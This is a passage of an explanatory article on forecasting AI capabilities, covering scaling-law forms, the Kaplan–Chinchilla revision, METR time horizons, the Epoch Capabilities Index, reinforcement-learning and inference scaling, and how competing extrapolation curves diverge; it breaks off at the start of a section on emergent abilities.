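# Choosing among scaling-law extrapolations when new AI capabilities keep emerging

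## What is being extrapolated, and why the choice of curve matters

AI forecasters try to estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a future date or a future size. Much of their work relies on extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past results and reading it at a point where no results exist yet. The method has merit because progress on several measures has been regular for years, and because other people can check the assumptions behind a curve more easily than those behind a hunch. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, count trends in computing power and the regularity of scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that carry real predictive signal. They also warn that the field has few resolved forecasts to check its methods against.

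More than one curve can fit any finite set of measurements, and two curves that fit equally well can diverge widely beyond the measured range.

### Loss, compute and the power law

A language model is a program that predicts text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at guessing the next word or piece of a word. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is usually calculated by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that came next, then averaging over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, though people in the field also use the word loosely for chips and data centers.

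A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to an input such as training compute, data or model size. The simplest form is a power law:

loss = k × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and k and b are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. Under a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor multiplies the loss by the same fraction wherever on the curve one starts. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.05. Increasing compute tenfold then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67 after one tenfold increase, 2.38 after two, and 2.12 after three.

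On ordinary axes this curve drops steeply and then flattens into what looks like a plateau. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100), the same curve is a straight line with slope −b. Researchers plot scaling laws this way because a straight line is easy to check by eye and easy to extend. But logarithmic axes also compress distances, so a gap between two lines that looks trivial at the right-hand edge of the plot can be very large in ordinary units.

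People care about loss mainly because of what it implies for *downstream tasks*, such as answering exam questions or fixing code. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. Loss can fall smoothly while a benchmark score stays near zero and then climbs within a narrow range of scale, so a good forecast of loss is not enough to forecast what a model can do. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score close to 100% and the scores can no longer show the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

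### Scaling laws and capability trends

Discussions of AI progress often conflate two kinds of extrapolation. One extends a scaling law over compute, using the performance of models of increasing size to predict how a model trained with ten times more compute will perform. The other extends a *capability trend* over calendar time, using the performance of the best models available each year to predict how good the best model will be in two years. Sarma and colleagues also treat compute-centric models and the extrapolation of empirical trends as separate methods.

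A scaling law and a trend over time are easy to confuse because both tend to appear as straight lines on a logarithmic plot, and because one can produce the other. If loss follows the power law above and developers quadruple their training compute every year, each year's loss will be 4^(−0.05), or about 0.93, times the previous year's. A plot of loss against date, with a logarithmic scale for loss only, is then a straight line. Its slope depends on b, which describes how models respond to compute, and on how fast companies buy and build computing power, which depends on budgets, chip factories and electricity. If spending stopped growing, the trend over time would go flat even if the scaling law still held perfectly.

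Compute is also only part of what moves a capability trend. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. New training methods can add abilities that the older formula did not describe, as happened with reasoning models, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A curve fitted to dates combines all of these effects into one number, so forecasters don't have to predict compute and algorithms separately, but they also can't see how much each contributes. Ho and colleagues say their own extrapolation does not account for the drivers of the trend, and that something might slow those drivers down.

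A scaling law and a capability trend need not fail together. A new training method can make an old scaling law useless for the latest models without disrupting the capability trend, because a steady supply of new methods helped produce that trend.

### The time horizon

Tracking a capability trend requires a measure that stays informative for both weak and strong models. One of the two most used is the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Most of the team worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

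To measure it, the researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script) and the longest took many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers estimated the time for 21 that lacked a human result. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. As one would expect, models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. For each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

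p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the two numbers to estimate. (Kwa and colleagues write the same curve in terms of logarithms.) When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is 50% whatever the value of β, so h is called the 50% time horizon. β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. A model with h of two hours and β of 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

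The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. METR (2026) writes the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is half an hour for the imaginary model just described. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, expressed as the time they take people, though newcomers often take it for the length of time an AI can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third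 of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How far such figures apply to ordinary work is disputed.

The trend is a simple regression of the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, across the whole period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

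### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other common measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score for each model that the research organization Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. It addresses the problem that models released years apart have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. A model from 2020 and one from 2026 may share no benchmark on which both scores fall between very low and perfect.

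*Item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, offers a way around this. Imagine students who sat different exams, with some overlap. A raw score of 70% says little until one knows how hard the exam was, and one learns how hard it was from how other students did on it, whose ability shows in turn in their results elsewhere. The method estimates the ability of all the test-takers and the difficulty of all the questions together, looking for the set of numbers that best accounts for every result at once. Ho and colleagues built the model behind the ECI in the same spirit, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

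score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each AI model has one capability number. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, a, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, the formula predicts about 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

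The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions, because the formula depends only on differences, and stretching the scale changes nothing if the slopes shrink to match. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one particular benchmark, and the published index uses a different scaling. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on the published scale of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Since the zero point is arbitrary, this doesn't mean that Astra is 1% better. A single score also averages over strengths and weaknesses. On software engineering alone, Lee reports that Fable 5.1 leads, 167 to 164.

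Both measures use a logistic curve to find the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time, but METR takes difficulty from human working time while the ECI infers it from the models' own results. The two agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so linear growth on their scale corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, in a roughly straight line, and by that conversion the time horizon would double about every four months.

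### One starting point, two doubling times

How much the choice of curve matters is easiest to see with numbers. In February 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its measurements, and after a correction in March METR put the model's 50% time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Call it 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it is

12 × 2^(m/d) hours.

The doubling time d has at least two defensible values, both from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the trend with a larger set of 228 tasks. A fit to models since 2019 gives a doubling time that METR reports as seven months. A fit to models since 2023 gives 131 days, or 4.3 months.

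| Months after February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22 hours | 32 hours | 1.5 |
| 12 | 39 hours | 83 hours | 2.1 |
| 24 | 130 hours | 575 hours | 4.4 |
| 36 | 425 hours | 3,980 hours | 9.4 |

Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours to a month. On the slower curve, AI would therefore succeed half the time on software tasks of a little over three weeks by February 2028. On the faster curve, it would do so on tasks of nearly three and a half months. Both forecasters used sound data, much of it the same, and made no arithmetical mistakes, but they disagreed about how far back to look.

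The gap between the curves looks smaller in calendar time than in hours. The faster curve reaches one working month in about June 2027, and the slower one reaches it about ten months later, in the spring of 2028. Which measure matters depends on what the forecast is for.

These forecasts are less precise than they look. The seven-month doubling time is rounded up from 196 days, or about 6.4 months, and using the unrounded number raises the slower forecast from 130 hours to about 160. The 95% interval around the faster doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which alone spreads the 24-month forecast from roughly 280 hours to 1,360. A fit to models since 2024 gives an even shorter doubling time of 89 days. The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. An error there would change both forecasts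 by the same factor, so it does not help anyone choose between them. Both 24-month forecasts are also far beyond 16 hours, the point above which METR regards measurements with that set of tasks as unreliable.

New results are slow to show which curve fits better. Nine months after February 2026, the curves had reached about 29 and 51 hours. That November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. A work week of about 40 hours falls between the two curves, but the comparison is loose because METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime. The new doubling time favors the faster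 curve, or an even faster one.

Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, faced this problem in January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she suspected that the recent pace was faster and raised her median forecast to 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by early March Cotra judged her software forecasts much too conservative. She had recognized that it was unclear which trend would hold and had leaned toward the faster one, but not far enough.

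A forecaster in that position needs a reason beyond good fit to extend one curve over another, since the other curves fit too. The forecast's uncertainty range needs to cover the chance of having picked the wrong curve as well as the scatter around the chosen one. Deciding when to abandon a curve is the hardest part, because a single surprising model may be noise, and waiting for enough models to be certain can take most of the period the forecast was meant to cover.

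## The curves forecasters choose from, and how new training methods changed them

Nearly every curve that forecasters use to extend a scaling law over compute is a power law with something added, such as a lower limit or a change of slope. Most curves they use to extend a capability trend over time are variations on exponential growth. In both cases, the constants depend on the recipe, meaning how developers built and trained the models behind the data. When the recipe changes, the old curve may need new constants, a new axis or a different form.

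### The power law and its floor

The power law introduced above implies that enough compute would bring a model's loss as close to zero as anyone likes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this form in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and found that loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.050) when developers split the compute well between a bigger model and more training. Their data showed no flattening, but they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect model could not give the right next word a probability of 1 every time.

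Most later work adds a floor:

loss = E + k × C^(−b)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and k and b describe only the loss above E. On logarithmic axes, this curve starts out nearly straight and flattens as the loss approaches E.

The further a forecast extrapolates, the more the floor matters. The earlier example's curve, which had no floor, went from 3.00 to 2.67 to 2.38 over two tenfold increases in compute. A curve with a floor of 1.8 and b = 0.138 also passes through 3.00 and 2.67, then gives 2.44, a difference of less than 3%. After six tenfold increases, the curve without a floor gives 1.50 and the curve with one gives 1.98.

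### Slow starts and breaks

Error rates on tasks often behave differently from loss. Very small models guess at random, so their scores stay flat over a range of sizes and start to improve only later. A power law cannot reproduce this, because in ordinary units it falls fastest at the start. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a form in 2022 that adds a starting plateau:

(y − y∞) / (y₀ − y)^a = b × x^(−c)

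Here y is the error rate and x is the scale, such as training compute or the amount of data. The constant y₀ is the error rate of random guessing, y∞ is the floor, and b and c set the position and steepness of the decline. When x is small, the right-hand side is large, so y must be very close to y₀ and the curve is flat. When x is large, y is close to the floor, the denominator hardly changes, and the curve becomes a power law with a floor. The constant a controls how strongly the curve stays near y₀, and setting a to zero removes the plateau.

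If a forecaster allows for plateaus, flat data are ambiguous. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that a flat stretch may mean the curve has reached its floor, or that a sharp drop is still to come.

A more flexible form comes from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, who took their inspiration from astrophysics. Their broken power law joins several power laws smoothly:

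y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × [the product, for i = 1 to n, of (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ × fᵢ)]

The constant a is again the limit, b sets the height, and c₀ is the slope of the first stretch on logarithmic axes. Each of the n breaks has its own position dᵢ, change in slope cᵢ, and constant fᵢ, which sets how gradual the change is. Well below dᵢ, the factor for that break is about 1 and has almost no effect. Well above dᵢ, it behaves like (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which adds cᵢ to the slope. If c₀ is 0.05 and a single break adds another 0.05, a tenfold increase in scale removes 11% of the loss above the limit before the break and 21% after it.

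A negative cᵢ flattens the curve or turns it upward. The formula can therefore describe double descent, in which performance gets worse for a while as scale increases and then improves again. The plateau form cannot, because it assigns only one scale to each error rate.

Far beyond the data, a broken power law continues its last slope until it nears the limit. With enough breaks it can match almost any smooth curve, though each break adds three constants. Caballero and colleagues report that a few breaks are usually enough and that the form extrapolated best on most of the tasks they compared. But a sharp break beyond the data has almost no effect on them, so no fit can reveal it. Lee and colleagues accepted this limitation in their own method, a neural network trained on simulated curves with random breaks. They did not train it to predict another break after a steady decline, because almost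 anything could follow, and allowing for that would make the forecasts too vague to use.

### Several inputs at once

All the curves so far have a single input, but developers choose the size of a model and the amount of training data separately. The most widely used formula with two inputs comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team trained to test its conclusions:

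loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The other letters are constants to estimate. Each fraction is the extra loss from having too few parameters or too little data. If a developer keeps making the model bigger without adding data, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the broken power law to any number of inputs. These can include model size, data, training steps, the steps a model takes when it is in use, and hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. For two inputs and one break, the basic building block is

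K = b × x₁^(−c₁) × x₂^(−c₂) × (1 + (x₁^(g₁) × x₂^(g₂) / d)^(1/|f|))^(−f)

The break now occurs where x₁^(g₁) × x₂^(g₂) equals d. Its position along one input therefore depends on the other, so that a larger model might reach the break with less data. Some blocks contain all the inputs that matter together. Others contain only one and describe the limit that a shortage of that input imposes, as the fractions do in the Chinchilla law. The complete formula combines groups of blocks:

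y = a₀ + 1 / (1/(Q₁ + 1/(Q₂ + 1/a₁)) + 1/a₂)

Q₁ is the sum of the blocks that describe ordinary learning, with extra terms for badly chosen hyperparameters. The part with Q₂ describes overfitting, the harm from training on the same data too many times, and is close to zero if the model sees each example only once. The best attainable score is a₀. When Q₁ is very large, as for a tiny model, y approaches a₀ + a₂, the worst possible score on the metric.

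With so many constants, one formula can cover cases that otherwise need separate laws, but fitting it takes more experimental data. If an experiment always increases model size and training data together, no formula fitted to the results can separate their effects.

### From Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's

The best-known revision of a scaling law concerned how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed budget a bigger model has to train on less data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with a thousand times more compute would build a model about 155 times bigger and train it on only 6.5 times more data. In the following years developers built ever larger models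 but trained many of them on about the same 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. They recorded which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also trained models of many sizes on nine fixed budgets and looked for the size at which the loss was lowest. Finally they fitted the two-input formula and found its minimum. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero gives

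N ∝ C^a, where a = β / (α + β)

If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and model size and data should grow at the same rate as compute increases. The three methods gave values for a of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. If a is 0.50, the best way to use a thousand times more compute is to increase both parameters and data about 32 times.

The team then tested the new rule directly. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, more than seven points higher than Gopher. A forecaster who had used Kaplan's law to predict the results of a given compute budget would have been describing models that were too large.

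It took longer to establish why Kaplan's data had led to a different conclusion. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down, and their results were worse than they could have been.

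Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced something close to Kaplan's exponent and then changed the procedure one step at a time. On one of their two datasets the exponent a moved as follows:

| Procedure | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
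| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The learning-rate decay that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected accounts for only a small part of the change. Leaving out the last layer undercounted compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warmup, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted so long that small models were still in it when they should have finished training. All the causes distorted results more for small models than for large ones, which changed the slope of the line.

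Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's count excluded the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which makes up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla law, simulated models in Kaplan's size range, and counted the parameters Kaplan's way. A power law fitted to the simulated results had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. With parameters counted this way, the relation at small sizes is actually a gentle curve that looks like a power law over a limited range, and its slope there does not hold for large models.

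The two explanations overlap, since both involve counting errors that matter most at small scale. The Chinchilla paper kept the power law but changed its constants, so even a careful extrapolation of the old line would have been wrong.

### How firmly the data fix the constants

Chinchilla's own constants needed correction too. The third of its three methods had given a slightly lower exponent than the others. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and repeated the fit. They got a floor E of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and a β of 0.37 instead of 0.28. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best solution. The published constants implied using about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The corrected ones imply about 20, which matches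 the other two methods and the model the team trained.

The same mistake also made the result look far too certain. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again by a more exact method and estimated an exponent near 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the width of the original range.

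Even when the fitting program is correct, several sets of constants may fit the data almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard procedure to four published sets of training runs. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit by between 2% and 180%. But in simulated data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. The factors are so large because loss falls slowly as compute increases, and where the curve is nearly flat, a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute.

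Researchers also continue to revise the formula itself. Kaplan and colleagues had combined model size and data in a different way:

loss = ((N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D)^(α_D)

The outer exponent makes the two shortages interact, whereas the Chinchilla law adds them. *Skaling* (2026) combines this interaction with Chinchilla's separate exponents, and the resulting form has smaller errors than Chinchilla's on the paper's data.

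Tuning small models well may matter more than any of these refinements. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They found no visible scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 hyperparameter settings at each size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small models are harder to tune, with only 7.9% of settings coming close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

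Lourie and colleagues also counted parameters in six different ways and got a reasonable law each time. The apparent conflict with Pearce and Song arises because the two teams asked different questions. Pearce and Song studied how to divide compute between model size and data, and the answer depends on how parameters are counted, while Lourie and colleagues studied how well a law predicts loss. Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that a missing or crooked trend among small models may reflect poor tuning and is weak evidence about how large models will behave.

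### Reinforcement learning needs its own axis

Reasoning models changed the training recipe more deeply than Chinchilla did. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers let it attempt problems and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. This reinforcement learning can take much less compute than pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, it took 3.75% as much, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). On a plot of performance against total training compute, such a model moves far up but barely to the right. The old scaling law has no term for reinforcement learning, so researchers measure its compute on a separate axis.

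Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip). They usually started from a model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they held back 1,000. Every 100 training steps they measured the pass rate on these 1,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each. To the results they fitted an S-shaped curve:

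R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. Written with error rates instead of pass rates, this curve is the plateau form of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues with its constant a set to 1.

The team compared training methods in short runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best of them into a recipe called ScaleRL. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well. They then trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 also predicted the rest well. With a larger model, they extrapolated from the first 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

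In the longest run, the pass rate leveled off near 0.65. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, while a power law fitted to the same points predicted 1.0, a perfect score. When the researchers dropped the results from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74 and the S-curve's stayed at 0.645. The two forms become the same when C is much larger than C_mid, so they differ mainly in how they fit the early and middle part of a run.

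A ceiling is not always the better assumption, however. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a simpler one that rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor:

R = R₀ + B × log(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute. This curve has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail for a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%. The researchers fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps extremely well (R² above 0.99 on average) and were often almost indistinguishable over that range. The run trained only on mathematics then kept rising and stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling. The run trained on mathematics and code leveled off, and the S-curve followed its average score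 better. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of training, that both curves are good approximations over a short range, which explains why a good fit was not enough to choose between them.

Their predictions were reliable for mathematics and less so for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to results on problems from the same set as the training problems, which are easier to predict. The successful extrapolations in both papers also extend to only two or three times the compute used to fit the curves, much less than forecasters usually extrapolate with a pretraining law.

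### Inference compute

Developers can also spend more compute on inference, that is, on running a model after training. They can let it reason for longer or have it try the same problem many times. For repeated, independent attempts the curve follows from probability. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

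If a model's chance p of solving a problem on each attempt is 1%, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. Researchers average the chance of at least one success in N attempts over all the problems in a benchmark and call the result Pass@N. As N grows, Pass@N levels off at the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving. It is an optimistic measure for practical use, since a person or program still has to recognize the correct attempt.

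Two models' performance curves can cross as inference compute increases. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original model rarely solved, one of their trained models improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% in one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. When curves cross, which model is better depends on how much compute each may use per problem, so a capability forecast needs to state that amount.

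### Curves over time

The simplest curve for a capability trend is the one already used for the time horizon, a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With y for the measure, t for the time in years and g for the number of doublings per year, it is

log₂ y = s + g × t

The constant s sets the starting level. Growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time of 1/g years. A piecewise line lets g jump to a new value at a certain date and continues at the latest pace indefinitely. It is the equivalent over time of a broken power law with a sharp break.

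Other curves let the pace change continuously. A quadratic adds a term:

log₂ y = s + g × t + q × t²

When q is positive, the number of doublings per year grows by the same amount every year. A negative q makes progress slow and eventually reverse, so the curve is a poor choice for long forecasts of a slowdown.

In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

log₂ y = s + (g/h) × (e^(h × t) − 1)

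Here h is the rate at which the pace increases, and the doubling time shrinks by the same percentage every *year*. If it shrinks by the same percentage with every *doubling* instead, the result is a hyperbola:

y = y₀ × (1 − t/T)^(−p)

In this formula, y₀ is the value at the start, p sets how steeply the curve climbs, and T is the date at which y becomes infinite. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … months. This sum never exceeds 60 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. No real quantity can become infinite, so a forecaster who uses a hyperbola has to assume that growth will stop following the curve before T.

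The table compares these curves for a hypothetical measure that starts at 1 with a doubling time of six months. The three accelerating curves also start with the same acceleration (q = 0.2, h = 0.2, and T = 5 with p = 6.93).

| Years | Exponential | Quadratic | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 28 | 30 | 34 |
| 3 | 64 | 223 | 298 | 573 |
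| 4 | 256 | 2,350 | 4,890 | 70,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32,800 | 149,000 | infinite |

The accelerating curves differ by only about 2% after one year, far too little to detect when measuring time horizons, but after four years the hyperbola is about 30 times as high as the quadratic. A forecaster may therefore have good evidence that progress is accelerating but be unable to tell which accelerating curve to extend.

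### Why a ceiling is hard to find early

The logistic curve has the opposite shape, with exponential growth that slows down and stops at a ceiling:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and m is the midpoint, the date when y reaches half of K. As an example, we can compare a curve with a ceiling of 100, a rate of 1 and a midpoint of 5 with an exponential that has the same starting value and rate.

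| t | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 99 |
| 8 | 95 | 2,000 |

Early on, the logistic curve falls short of exponential growth by a fraction roughly equal to the share of the ceiling it has already reached. That shortfall is the only evidence of the ceiling in the data. At t = 3 it is about 11%, and a forecaster who doesn't know the growth rate in advance has even less evidence of the ceiling. An exponential with a rate of 0.96 instead of 1 stays within 4% of all four logistic values from t = 0 to t = 3, and it gives about 1,450 at t = 8. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and the original start and rate gives 13.3 at t = 3 and about 670 at t = 8. By the midpoint, the logistic curve is at about half the exponential value, and the gap is easy to see.

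Epidemic forecasters face the same difficulty. In the simplest models, the total number of cases in an outbreak follows a logistic curve, whose ceiling is the number of people who will ever catch the disease. Forecasters can estimate from early counts how fast the disease is spreading, but they can tell almost nothing about the ceiling until a substantial share of those people have fallen ill. Uneven testing can easily distort the counts by more than the few percent that would distinguish one ceiling from another. People also change their behavior during an outbreak, which moves the ceiling.

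Studies of language models have the same problem estimating the loss's floor, the lowest value the curve approaches. When Lourie and colleagues repeated their estimates with different samples of 128 runs, the fitted curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. They concluded that such estimates are unreliable until the curve has begun to level off. The treatment of the floor also changed the result of a comparison between two ways of arranging a model's layers. When each design had its own floor, the fitted curves predicted that the trailing design would overtake the other beyond the sizes tested, but when the designs shared a floor, it never caught up.

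The ceiling of 0.645 that Khatri and colleagues found from half a training run is a weak counterexample, because their fitting procedure considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80 and midpoints of up to 40,000 GPU-hours. The fit used data up to 50,000 GPU-hours, so it could only describe a run that was already past its midpoint. Limits like these are reasonable when a researcher has seen many similar runs, but a forecaster of AI capabilities in general has no such experience. The forecaster can at least set the ceiling for a benchmark score at 100%, while the time horizon has no known maximum.

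Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to the recipe that produced it. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer reasoning also raised it, but slowed progress at first. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. If developers keep finding improvements like these, a logistic curve fitted to one recipe will badly underestimate the capability trend.

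## Why abilities can appear suddenly

The curves in the previous section work only when there is a trend to extend. Emergent abilities show no trend in smaller models, which score no better than random guessing. Researchers have traced the later jump in scores to how people score answers, chance in training, and thresholds in what a network learns, and each cause requires a different kind of forecast.

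### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concludes that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted such an ability. Its examples come from published tests of five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In most of these tests, the model saw a few solved examples in its prompt and then answered a new question.

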